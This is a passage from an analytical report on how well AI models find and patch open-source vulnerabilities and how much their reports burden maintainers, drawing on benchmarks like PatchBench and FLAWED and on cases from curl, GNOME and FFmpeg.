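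Schneier also said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One of his readers pointed out that he could not know this without the missing data.

Coordinated disclosure gives Anthropic a good reason to withhold details, since over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed in April. Its claims still need evidence, though, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some were hard to verify. Anthropic offers three partial substitutes for the withheld details.

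Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can write a different document that matches it. Anthropic computes a hash from the details of a finding, including the project, description and severity ratings, and at first publishes only the hash. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the details, and anyone can recompute the hash to check whether Anthropic has changed them. Anthropic never deletes a hash, so outsiders can see how many findings it later withdraws.

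The ledger makes it hard to rewrite a finding afterwards, but a hash doesn't show whether the finding is real. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, about a fifth as many as there were candidates. Its dates are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Anthropic takes them from its own records, and some are earlier than the day it computed the hash.

The outside firms test whether a flaw is real. They are separate companies with reputations to protect, but Anthropic engaged them and chooses what they see. The public can't inspect their work until Anthropic publishes the finding.

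Published CVEs are the best of the three, because outsiders can read them, look at the repaired code and ask the maintainers. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE numbers and 503 security advisories on GitHub. Some findings had received both, and some entries were not yet public. The public ones include flaws in the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL, the web server nginx and the database PostgreSQL. Companies of all kinds run this software on their servers, so these entries support premise 2 directly. But they cover at most 2% of the candidates, and Schneier's complaint still applies to most of the rest.

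## What makes a patch correct, and how often models write one

Premise 3 is that the labs' models can write patches that remove vulnerabilities and break nothing else. Although a crash can prove that libpicture has an overflow, no single run of the program can prove that a patch has removed it. Published success rates for models from mid-2026 range from 26% to more than 97%, largely because researchers define success differently.

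### Four standards

There are four standards for a patch, and each includes the ones before it.

1. The input that exposed the flaw no longer crashes the program.
2. The program passes the project's tests, which are checks its developers wrote to confirm that it works.
3. The patch closes every known route to the flaw.
4. The patch changes nothing else in the program's behaviour.

Suppose libpicture has one function that opens pictures at full size and another that makes thumbnails, and both use the same routine to copy picture data into memory. A model receives a damaged photograph, 5,000 pixels wide, that causes the overflow when libpicture opens it at full size.

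A crude patch would reject every picture more than 4,000 pixels wide. The damaged photograph would no longer crash libpicture, but the project's tests would fail because one of them opens a panorama wider than that.

A better patch would make the full-size function check that the data fits before copying it. This patch would pass all the tests, but the thumbnail function would still call the copying routine without a check, so an attacker could send the same photograph to a service that makes thumbnails.

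Moving the check into the copying routine would protect both functions. But if the model assumed that each dot takes three bytes, as in an ordinary photograph, the patched version would reject pictures with transparent areas. Those take four bytes per dot, and libpicture has always set aside enough memory for them. The maintainer would hear about the mistake from users, because none of the tests includes such a picture. To meet all four standards, the check has to be in the copying routine and compare the data with the memory that libpicture set aside.

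A computer can check the first two standards if the project has good tests. The third usually requires someone to work out the root cause of the crash. The fourth is easiest to check by comparing the patched program with a version known to be correct. Meta (2025) built this kind of check into AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for AI repairs of flaws found by fuzzing. But a lab that has just found a new flaw has no correct version to compare with.

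In their survey, Lbath and colleagues count a patch as correct only if it removes the bug's root cause without breaking the software. They treat passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. They also found that researchers have measured patching less than any other part of the work.

### The same patches under stricter checks

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how much the standard for a correct patch matters. It starts from SEC-bench, an existing benchmark of 300 old flaws in C and C++ programs. An agent passes if its patch stops the one crash it was given. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks with a budget of at most $5 per task.

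The flaws and their repairs were public, so the models may have seen the answers in training. To test this, Shen and colleagues compared the agents' patches with the developers' own, ignoring comments and the wording of error messages. On average, 25% were extremely similar. Some of these matches may be coincidental, since two programmers working independently might write the same one-line size check. But the similarity makes a high score on old flaws less impressive.

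The agents also tended to patch the place where the program crashed. A crash report lists the functions that were active at the time, but the root cause may be in none of them. For 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the listed functions. In 64% of these cases, the agent changed a listed function and still passed.

One such case was an old flaw in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes packed a function's arguments wrongly, and the program crashed later, when another component tried to read them. The developers corrected the compiler, while the agent added a check to one of several routines that read arguments. The other routines could still crash, and the patched program could silently produce wrong results.

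Shen and colleagues then built PatchBench, a harder benchmark with 213 tasks from 32 projects. They chose flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. They moved these flaws into newer versions of the same projects and altered the surrounding code so that a memorised patch would no longer work. They also inspected every reference fix by hand, because some official security fixes had not removed the root cause and many included unrelated changes.

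To pass, a patch has to prevent the crashes triggered by additional inputs from a fuzzer. The patched program must also pass the project's tests and, on harmless inputs, give the same output as a version with the reference fix.

The best three of the 11 agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of the tasks. Their scores fell to between 75% and 82% with the additional crashing inputs, and to roughly half with the checks on behaviour. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent, and performance levelled off well before spending reached five times the usual budget.

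A lab that checked these agents' patches only against the original crash would therefore have accepted nearly all of them, and about half of those would have been wrong. That share isn't a fair estimate for vulnerabilities in general, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose ones that shortcuts don't fix.

### The FLAWED study

1Password, which makes a password manager, published a more pessimistic study in August 2026. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities. These were in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the email server Exim, the messaging system ActiveMQ, Spring AI (a toolkit for building AI applications) and Google's coding tool Gemini CLI.

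Each official fix changed several files, functions or code paths. All six flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

In each run, a model wrote a patch in one attempt, revised it with the help of an automatic check, or explored the code freely. Each flaw had nine prompts, which differed in style, completeness and accuracy, and some contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. With 20 attempts for each combination, the two models produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official fix, leaving 6,080.

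A patch counted as successful if it achieved "full remediation of all known exploit paths with no erroneous changes to application behavior", which corresponds to the fourth standard. Both models graded every patch, including their own, in a fresh session. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two grades and flagged disagreements for human review. The results therefore depend heavily on the judgement of the models being tested.

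1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the main results:

- 26.0% of the patches met the success criterion.
- 20.1% closed the vulnerability but wrongly changed something else, for example by rejecting valid inputs.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability open, introduced a new one, or both.

Most of the last group failed to close the flaw. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports that 49.3% of all patches left at least one exploit path open, while 2.2% introduced a new one. The models often focused on the attack they had been shown and missed similar paths elsewhere, as in the libpicture patch that leaves out thumbnails.

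More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were also fragile. In Spring AI, text from users could reach a component that evaluates it as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the text before it reached that component. A sound fix would have replaced the component with a restricted version, so it wouldn't matter which characters got through.

Models were much less likely to write a successful patch when they received incorrect guidance. According to 1Password, the share of fully successful patches was 31% with only correct guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance. Underhill's August figures were 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with incorrect guidance. The first two of these probably include patches that closed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour, though that doesn't explain why the two sources' figures for incorrect guidance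 are nearly identical. Models often followed incorrect guidance even when their own tests contradicted it. A lab that passes a mistaken diagnosis from the model that found a flaw to the model that repairs it could therefore do worse than if it passed on none.

### Objections to FLAWED

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the study and called it misleading. Wheeler summarises the firm's objections in the OpenSSF guide *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. Some prompts contained instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and the models used their default reasoning settings rather than the highest ones. Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the attack supplied with the task, but acknowledged that this figure greatly overstates how often the models repaired the bug.

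Both FLAWED and its critic Hussain have ties to Trail of Bits. The firm was a partner in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and FLAWED includes a case study of two patches from that programme. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) notes that Trail of Bits was the most recent former employer of all three FLAWED authors. Hussain, who also once worked there, criticises FLAWED for arithmetic errors and for neglecting earlier research, including AutoPatchBench.

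1Password has since said that its constraints may have limited what the models could do, but it defends them as plausible conditions for a developer, who may well misunderstand a bug. That defense is reasonable for an ordinary company, but less so for a frontier lab, which can use its best model at its highest setting and let it run tests without a time limit. FLAWED therefore probably underestimates what such a lab could achieve on the same six flaws.

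Published success rates from this study vary widely. Besides the 86% from Trail of Bits, CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives 47%, close to the 46.1% of patches that closed the vulnerability whether or not they changed anything else. The study's own criterion gives 26.0%. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* reports that 17% of patches robustly fix the underlying flaw.

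### Results on other flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge tested automatic patching before these studies. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition, which ended in 2025. The finalists' systems searched real open-source projects for flaws planted by the organisers and tried to repair them without human help. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* that the systems found 54 of 70 flaws and correctly patched 43 (61% of the 70). Shen and colleagues count 63 planted flaws rather than 70. They also cite a study of patches by Team Atlanta, one of the leading entrants, and by Anthropic's Claude Code. Patches from both could pass all the automatic checks, but between 16% and 38% of them were still wrong.

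Xu and colleagues compared four ways of building a patching system on 19 Java flaws from the competition. In a fixed workflow, the model writes a patch at a set point in a sequence of steps. A single-agent system lets one model plan its own steps, and a multi-agent system divides the work among several. The fourth type was a general coding agent, Claude Code, which repaired 16 of the 19 flaws. The best specialised system, a multi-agent one using GPT-5, repaired 13. The difference is small, but it suggests that a lab may not need a special patching system.

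A patch passed if it stopped the crash and the project's tests succeeded. The systems could see the code change that had introduced each flaw, an advantage a lab usually lacks with an old library.

*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task with 100 real vulnerabilities from 60 Python projects. The best agent, OpenHands using Claude Sonnet 4, repaired 41. The same model repaired only four when it was given the faulty file and asked for a patch. The agent could run the program, see what failed and revise its work. Much of the improvement in AI patching may therefore come from better tools and testing as well as better models.

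Each Vul4Py flaw comes with a security test and the project's ordinary tests. Of 119 patches that passed the security test, 15 failed the ordinary tests because they broke something else. Bui and colleagues confirmed by hand that 98 of the remaining 104 were equivalent to the developers' own fixes, so passing both kinds of test was a good sign here that a patch was correct. But the developers wrote the security tests to accompany their fixes, when they already understood the flaws. A lab working on a new vulnerability has to write that test itself or have a model write it, and a model that misunderstands the flaw may repeat the mistake in the test.

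### Why the success rates differ

The results vary with the standard, the difficulty of the flaws and the system under test.

| Source | Flaws | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, using SEC-bench | 300 in C and C++ | The supplied crash stops | 97.3% (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Xu and colleagues | 19 in Java | The crash stops and the tests pass | 84% (Claude Code) |
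| Bui and colleagues | 100 in Python | The security test and ordinary tests pass | 41% (OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Shen and colleagues, using PatchBench | 213 in C and C++ | Related crashes stop, the tests pass and behaviour matches | 59% (best agent, as reported by Wheeler) |
| Mierczuk and colleagues | 6 complex flaws | All known routes closed, with no erroneous changes | 26.0% (average of both models) |

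The standard for correctness alone accounts for a large part of the gap. On PatchBench, stricter checks cut the leading agents' scores on the same flaws by almost half. The range of figures quoted from FLAWED also suggests a large effect, although Trail of Bits counted only some of the patches.

The effect of difficulty is harder to isolate. 1Password reports that success rates varied considerably among its six vulnerabilities, all of which needed complicated fixes. Wheeler points out that many vulnerabilities can be fixed by changing only one line or a few neighbouring lines, and that AI can be especially good at these once someone has identified the problem. A missing size check in libpicture would probably be one of them. None of the five results in the table comes from applying the strictest standard to an ordinary mix of flaws, such as the thousands that Anthropic has reported to maintainers.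 A lab could run that test on flaws maintainers have already repaired.

Newer models will probably do better, but it is unclear by how much. CyberScoop notes that 1Password did not test Claude Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. The 97.3% on SEC-bench came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which still often patched the site of the crash instead of the root cause. Vul4Py used a model from May 2025, so its 41% is weak evidence of what the labs can do now.

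### How CodeMender checks its patches

Google's CodeMender is meant to avoid superficial fixes. When OSS-Fuzz finds a crash, it sends CodeMender the details and the relevant source code. Kilian and Ingram say the agent explores several explanations and paths through the code in parallel, and settles on a root cause before it writes the patch. CodeMender then checks in an isolated environment that the patched program compiles, the crash no longer occurs and the project's functional tests still pass.

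As described, these automatic tests cover the first two standards. The search for a root cause should help with the third, and OSS-Fuzz, which keeps testing the project, may later find a route that the patch missed. A patch could still change unusual behaviour that the project's tests don't cover, and the Google engineers who review every patch for now would need to notice it. The PatchBench results are a reason to keep this review until Google can show that the automatic checks catch patches that only appear correct.

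Google has not published how many CodeMender patches maintainers have accepted through OSS-Fuzz. Its earlier figure of 72 security fixes contributed in six months doesn't show how many patches CodeMender wrote, or how many of them Google or the maintainers rejected. An acceptance rate would be useful because maintainers know how their programs are supposed to behave and have no stake in CodeMender's success.

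### Patching without expert review

Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025, AI agents could patch real vulnerabilities without human intervention. So models can patch software alone at least some of the time, but most of the evidence is against installing their patches unchecked.

TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* quotes the FLAWED researchers calling the expected value of an unreviewed AI patch "a net-negative by a considerable margin". Their figures don't quite establish this. Almost half of the patches removed the vulnerability, and a patch that fails to remove it but changes nothing else leaves the program about as vulnerable as before. The claim depends on how much harm comes from broken features, occasional new vulnerabilities and the false belief that an old one is gone. That belief may do the most harm, because people stop looking for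 a flaw they think is fixed.

People write bad patches too. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that FLAWED doesn't compare its 26% with anything, and says that the first human fix was also defective in the two codebases where FLAWED gives enough information to check. Two cases are too few to give a rate. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely, but those were finished fixes, while the FLAWED figures are for first drafts. None of these studies compared AI and human patches after the same review, which would be a fairer test.

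Review may also use up much of the time the model saves. Wheeler quotes the FLAWED researchers' argument that judging a complicated patch can take as much understanding as writing a correct one. This applies less to simple fixes, which are quicker to read. Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that a second automated tool could check most patches, so people could concentrate on those that look wrong. Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running the code rather than just reading it, and to keep domain experts as the final reviewers for now.

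Whether a lab needs an expert also depends on where the patch will be used. If the lab patches only its own copy of libpicture, it can test the patch on the kinds of pictures its users upload, and undo it if something breaks. If it sends the patch upstream, the new version may have to open files from a hospital's scanner or a museum's archive, of a kind that nobody at the lab has seen. The maintainer is the person most likely to know about those files.

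## How much maintainers can take in

Premise 4 is that maintainers are able and willing to take in the labs' reports and patches. Whether they are able to depends mostly on how many hours they have. In the libpicture example, the lab's engineers checked 20 candidate findings and were left with nine new flaws. Suppose each report takes the maintainer two to eight hours, and the maintainer has three hours a week. Nine reports will then take up all of that time for six to 24 weeks. If the lab sends all 20 candidates unchecked, they will take three months to a year.

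These numbers are realistic. The two to eight hours come from Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of OpenSSF, in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, an article on the news site Axios. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) thought some of his colleagues on curl's security team might have three hours a week for the project.

### What one report costs

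The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other software for running large online services, warned in April 2026 that people without expertise could now find real vulnerabilities or produce convincing false reports with minimal effort.

According to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), maintainers who receive a report still have to verify the claim, judge how much it matters, write a patch, and find out when the bug entered the code. They also have to write a public advisory explaining the flaw and discuss all of this with the person who reported it. In 2025, when most reports to curl were wrong, Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total, usually just to reject it. CNCF says that evaluating a report can take hours or days.

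All of these estimates come from people who feel overworked, and nobody seems to have timed the work. But even the lowest estimate is far longer than it takes someone to send another report.

AI has also made the reports longer. *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* describes reports as long as a blog post, with more than five headings, that take longer to judge, whether or not the flaw is real. Maintainers can use AI to sort them, as CNCF recommends, but someone still has to take responsibility for the code in the next release.

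### From bad reports to good ones

curl went from mostly worthless reports to mostly useful ones in less than a year. It ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2025 it received about two reports a week, and only about 5% of them described a real vulnerability. Stenberg classed about 20% as "AI slop", and suspected that AI had written many of the others too. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* announced that the programme would close on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

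In March, curl went back to taking reports through HackerOne, a site that manages them, but without paying for them. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop then stopped being a problem. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability rose to 15% or 16%, slightly above its level before AI. According to a later post, about another 43% described ordinary bugs, so nearly 60% of the reports identified a real fault in curl.

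Better models probably explain much of the improvement, but ending the rewards may have helped. Michael Catanzaro handled vulnerability reports for GNOME, the desktop software on many Linux computers. In GNOME's *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026), he writes that most AI-generated reports are now good, except those from people hoping for a reward.

Correct bug reports can be harder on maintainers than wrong ones. Work on a wrong report ends once somebody establishes that it is wrong, but a correct one still requires the maintainer to write and test a patch, publish an advisory and release a new version. Maintainers also find real flaws harder to ignore. Stenberg says the curl team feels obliged to fix problems in software it has helped put on devices worldwide. If the team refused to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, someone else could assign one on appeal.

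The number of reports was rising too. In early 2025, curl received two reports a week and 5% were valid, so it had to deal with one real vulnerability about every ten weeks. By April 2026 it was getting a report every 20 hours, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 April. If 15% or 16% of those were valid, curl had a real vulnerability to deal with every five or six days, about 13 times the early 2025 rate. By November 2026, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

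Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. He had asked on social media, where people with the same problem were probably more likely to answer.

### Google and FFmpeg

FFmpeg's dispute with Google in autumn 2025 began before the flood of good reports and was mainly about who should write the fixes. In August, Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI bug-finding system, had found about 20 vulnerabilities in several open-source projects. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that Google told FFmpeg about some of them in August and September and later listed them on a public tracker. Google rated most of these low or medium in severity and supplied no patches.

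One of the flaws was a buffer overflow in code for playing video from Rebel Assault, a 30-year-old game. FFmpeg fixed it, then complained on X on 31 October. In the post, which Roberts quotes in *AI vulnerability reporting fails maintainers*, FFmpeg asked if it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to "run AI to find security issues on people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix them. Three days later, FFmpeg wrote that "the core of the debate is Google should send patches."

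FFmpeg had a strong case when it complained about Google's AI bug reports. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reports that volunteers write almost all of FFmpeg, and that much of the code is in assembly language, which is hard to work with. Google uses FFmpeg in Chrome and YouTube, and that October it had unveiled CodeMender, a system that could write patches.

Robert Graham, a security expert, defended Google's reporting, though he thought FFmpeg was "justifiably upset". He argued that attackers would learn the same AI techniques within six months to a year, so it was better for Google to find the flaws first. The flaw matters wherever a program will open the old game's files, because an attacker can send a file in an old format as easily as one in a new format.

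Graham's argument supports reporting the flaws, but it doesn't explain why Google should leave the repairs to volunteers. Nothing he said conflicts with FFmpeg's request for patches.

It is less clear how much a patch would have helped. Casey John Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, told Roberts's colleagues that the hard part for maintainers is working out how to test the code. Catanzaro says that reviewing proposed fixes is "more unwelcome work" for people who already have too much. Stenberg is more positive and, in a guide to reporting vulnerabilities, asks for even an imperfect patch, because getting 80% of the way still helps. A patch therefore seems to reduce the maintainer's work without removing it.

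### Maintainers at their limit

GNOME's bug bounty gives some idea of how long it takes to clear a surge of reports. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the programme, which covered only three libraries because GNOME wanted to avoid a large number of reports. It received 150 reports in 2025 and 122 in less than two months of 2026. Catanzaro asked for it to end. The last report came in on 23 February, but GNOME didn't finish accepting valid ones until September.

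During those seven months, professional triagers examined GNOME's reports before Catanzaro saw them, much as Anthropic's security firms check its findings. This evidently did not remove enough of the work. GNOME accepted 71 of the 298 reports the programme received in total.

Giving maintainers longer to respond may not help much. In July 2026, GNOME (2026) reported that almost all of its maintainers either fixed a vulnerability within one to three weeks or did not fix it at all. Catanzaro, who had tracked GNOME's security reports since 2020, therefore cut the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30. He was tired of the job and announced in the same post that he would stop doing it. By October, nobody had volunteered to replace him.

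curl is better placed than most projects, since paying customers allow Stenberg and some others to work on it full time. It still struggled. Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026 mentions 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as curl used to get in two months. That month he wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

The curl team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called this "possibly our best project decision in a long while". Maintainers went on holiday or worked on features they had neglected. The relief was temporary. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) described an October release that fixed 22 flaws at once. Later that month, the team began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public, hoping that more people would share the work. According to the announcement,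 which Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* follows up, all the key maintainers felt overloaded.

Larger projects have the same problem at a later stage. CNCF says that many projects are stuck at triage, while Kubernetes, which has better procedures, is also starting to get stuck on developing and releasing fixes. Smaller projects may get fewer reports but have nobody to handle a sudden increase. Robinson told Axios that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week and less popular ones about one a month, and that some now receive hundreds at once.

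In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that several maintainers had also told it they were severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. At the time, Anthropic was waiting to report another 827 confirmed flaws that it considered serious.

### From disclosure to patch

Anthropic's dashboard shows what happened next. "Reported" here means that Anthropic had told the maintainers, not that it had told the public.

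| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported findings | 281 | 680 |
| Findings reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |

Over those 164 days, reported findings grew by 3,491, or about 21 a day, while patched findings grew by 532, or about three a day. Although the share with a patch doubled, the number without one tripled. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers would have needed almost four years to patch the remaining findings at the same pace.

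By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the findings, or 71%. At least 3,006 of those findings had no known patch, so lost or ignored emails can explain only a minority of the backlog. But a response doesn't mean the maintainer agreed with the report.

There are several reasons not to read the 4,458 as a count of dangerous flaws that maintainers have failed to fix.

Some of the reports were recent. If Anthropic sent them at a steady rate, about 1,900 were less than 90 days old on 2 November, and their maintainers still had time under the usual deadline. This leaves about 2,500 older findings without a known patch. The rate may not have been steady, but everything Anthropic had reported by 22 May was well past 90 days by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 findings, 967 would remain. (Anthropic has since withdrawn some findings as duplicates, so the true minimum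 is probably a little lower.)

When maintainers don't announce a fix, Anthropic has to look for the patch itself, using Claude. It believes it misses some patches but hasn't estimated how many.

The largest uncertainty comes from the unchecked findings, which make up 63% of the total. False positives never get patched, and neither do real bugs that maintainers see no reason to fix, so both stay in the unpatched total. They make the backlog look more dangerous than it is, although somebody still had to spend time reading them.

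By 22 May, maintainers had patched 14% of the findings that Anthropic classed as high or critical, but only 22 of the other 1,066, or 2%. They were probably dealing with the serious flaws first, as they should when they can't deal with everything. Anthropic's headline figures for November don't include a matching comparison.

Some evidence also suggests that maintainers as a whole are coping. Lbath and colleagues examined the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures, a broader source of evidence than complaints from a few projects. They found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while the time from report to fix did not change noticeably. But that time can be measured only for flaws that have been fixed. If maintainers fix some flaws as quickly as before and leave more of the others unfixed, as GNOME's do, the usual time could stay the same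 while the backlog grows. Anthropic's figure of two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw has the same problem, because most of the serious flaws it had reported were still unpatched when it published the figure.

### Whether labs add to the load

A lab's reports might not add much work if someone else would have sent them anyway. Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email on 5 November, after curl had signed up for its scans. Stenberg writes that many people have capable models and would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. Catanzaro argues that projects have to accept AI reports because attackers will certainly scan the code if its developers don't.

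If they are right, one organised batch from a lab could even save maintainers work by replacing dozens of overlapping reports from strangers. Anthropic's batch included demonstrations of the flaws and, in many cases, patches. Some patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to study the long report and write the fix.

The batch was still a burden, and Stenberg spread the 45 findings over several days to soften the effect on the team. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one suggested a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. Many involved situations that no user had run into, so probably no one would have missed the fixes. Stenberg said that curl might reconsider taking part if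 the findings stayed this trivial.

Seven weeks earlier, a researcher at Anthropic had sent curl a single report of a much more serious flaw, with a demonstration that Stenberg called awesome. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg described the flaw as one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time.

The two cases suggest that even an overloaded project can handle a serious flaw quickly when the report is good, and that the many minor findings wear maintainers down. So premise 4 is plausible for a lab that reports a few serious, checked flaws at a time, but not for one that passes on everything its models find. In libpicture's case, the lab could report the overflow first and ask the maintainer when to send the other eight reports. Those eight flaws would stay in the code in the meantime, and an attacker with a similar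 model might find them before the maintainer has time to fix them.

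## Ways for a lab to contribute upstream

Premise 4 also requires that maintainers be willing to take the help, and that depends a good deal on what the lab offers. For the overflow in libpicture, the lab could choose among five forms of help:

- A report explains the flaw and how to reproduce it. The maintainer still has to confirm it, write a fix and test the result.
- A report with a proposed patch adds a suggested change, which the maintainer can use, rewrite or ignore.
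- A finished pull request is a change submitted through the project's normal process, usually with tests. The maintainer reviews it and, if satisfied, merges it into the official version.
- An engineer working with the project first asks what the maintainer wants, then checks findings, writes patches and answers questions about them.
- A tool handed to the maintainers, such as free access to a model, lets them scan their own code when they have time.

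A maintainer who knows the code well may find it quicker to write a fix than to review a stranger's, so more help isn't always better. In June 2026, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, received a private report of several security problems. They wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. But a lone volunteer with three hours a week would probably prefer to have an engineer's help.

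Four programmes from 2026 combine these forms in different ways. OpenAI runs Patch the Planet, and Anthropic runs OSS Scanner, the service that sent curl its 45 findings. Google delivers CodeMender's patches through OSS-Fuzz. Microsoft and GitHub's pilot is code-named MDASH.

| Programme | Who validates | Who writes the fix | Who decides | Did the project opt in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet | Security engineers, by hand | Usually the engineers, sometimes the maintainers | Maintainers, who also control disclosure | Yes |
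| OSS Scanner | AI agents, then the maintainers | Maintainers, sometimes starting from the model's patch | Maintainers | Yes |
| CodeMender through OSS-Fuzz | Automatic tests and, for now, Google engineers | CodeMender | Maintainers, once Google has approved the patch | To OSS-Fuzz, but patches come unless the project opts out |
| MDASH | Microsoft and GitHub researchers | Maintainers, starting from a proposed solution | Maintainers | The organisers drew on projects that GitHub funds |

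### Engineers who bring patches

OpenAI runs Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, whose engineers do most of the work. They first talk to a project's maintainers about what it needs and which parts of the code have had little attention. An engineer then uses OpenAI's models to work on the project for a week. Before sending the maintainers anything, the engineers reproduce each problem, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct the severity rating. OpenAI considers this review very valuable because even frontier models produce many false positives.

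Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that in the first week, the engineers opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues (public bug reports or requests) across 19 projects. Maintainers merged 37 pull requests and closed 19 issues with a fix. A public list by Trail of Bits (2026) shows that the other 27 pull requests were still open. The list also includes the eight aiohttp fixes, so the 37 may include patches that Trail of Bits prompted but did not write.

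These numbers leave out most of the privately reported flaws but include work that has little to do with vulnerabilities. The engineers added an automatic check for weaknesses in python.org's build process, proposed new features for RustCrypto, a collection of cryptography libraries, and clarified a confirmation message in the software behind Python's package registry. Trail of Bits thinks its best contributions may not have been bug fixes. Maintainers may well be more welcoming to someone who also does jobs they had been putting off.

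Later in 2026, Trail of Bits reported these totals for 72 codebases:

- 2,055 issues reported
- 679 patches written
- 472 patches merged
- 207 patches still open

Maintainers had therefore merged about 70% of the patches. The true acceptance rate could be lower, because all 679 patches in the total are either merged or open. Either maintainers had rejected none or, more likely, the total leaves out the rejected ones.

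Two thirds of the issues had no patch, even though paid engineers were there to write them. Some won't need one, because Trail of Bits's count includes reports closed during triage. 23% of the issues had led to a merged patch, compared with 12% of the findings Anthropic had reported by November. The engineers' help probably explains part of the gap, but the projects in Patch the Planet had also asked to take part, and not all of their issues were security flaws.

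The maintainers quoted on the programme's website are enthusiastic. One said the findings came with "working patches that only needed minor tweaks on our side". Another praised the findings but added, "It will take us a while to get through them all." Trail of Bits chose these comments, so they show what the programme can achieve but not how it usually performs. OpenAI says the programme has also dealt with at least one emergency, a critical PHP flaw that one of its partners found.

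This kind of help takes a lot of skilled labour, though less than one might expect. Anthropic has reported findings to 680 projects. Giving each a week of an engineer's time would keep about 15 engineers busy for a year, though a week might only be enough to start on a large project. The harder part may be finding 15 people who are good enough.

### Unreviewed reports for projects that want them

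Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models were finding flaws faster than people could check them. Projects that join the free service receive the model's reports without waiting for human review.

A core maintainer applies for the project and supplies build instructions. Anthropic checks by hand that the applicant is a core maintainer. Its models then scan the code periodically, other AI agents check the findings, and the project gets a bundle of reports by email. Each report explains the flaw and how to reproduce it, and some include a patch. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, adds that maintainers can specify which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what kind of patches they want. They can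 pause the reports or leave at any time. The usual 90-day deadline does not apply unless Anthropic later validates a finding through its normal process.

Anthropic had professional testers examine 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, drawn from 48 projects. The model had rated every finding high or critical. The testers judged that 85 (88%) met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid.

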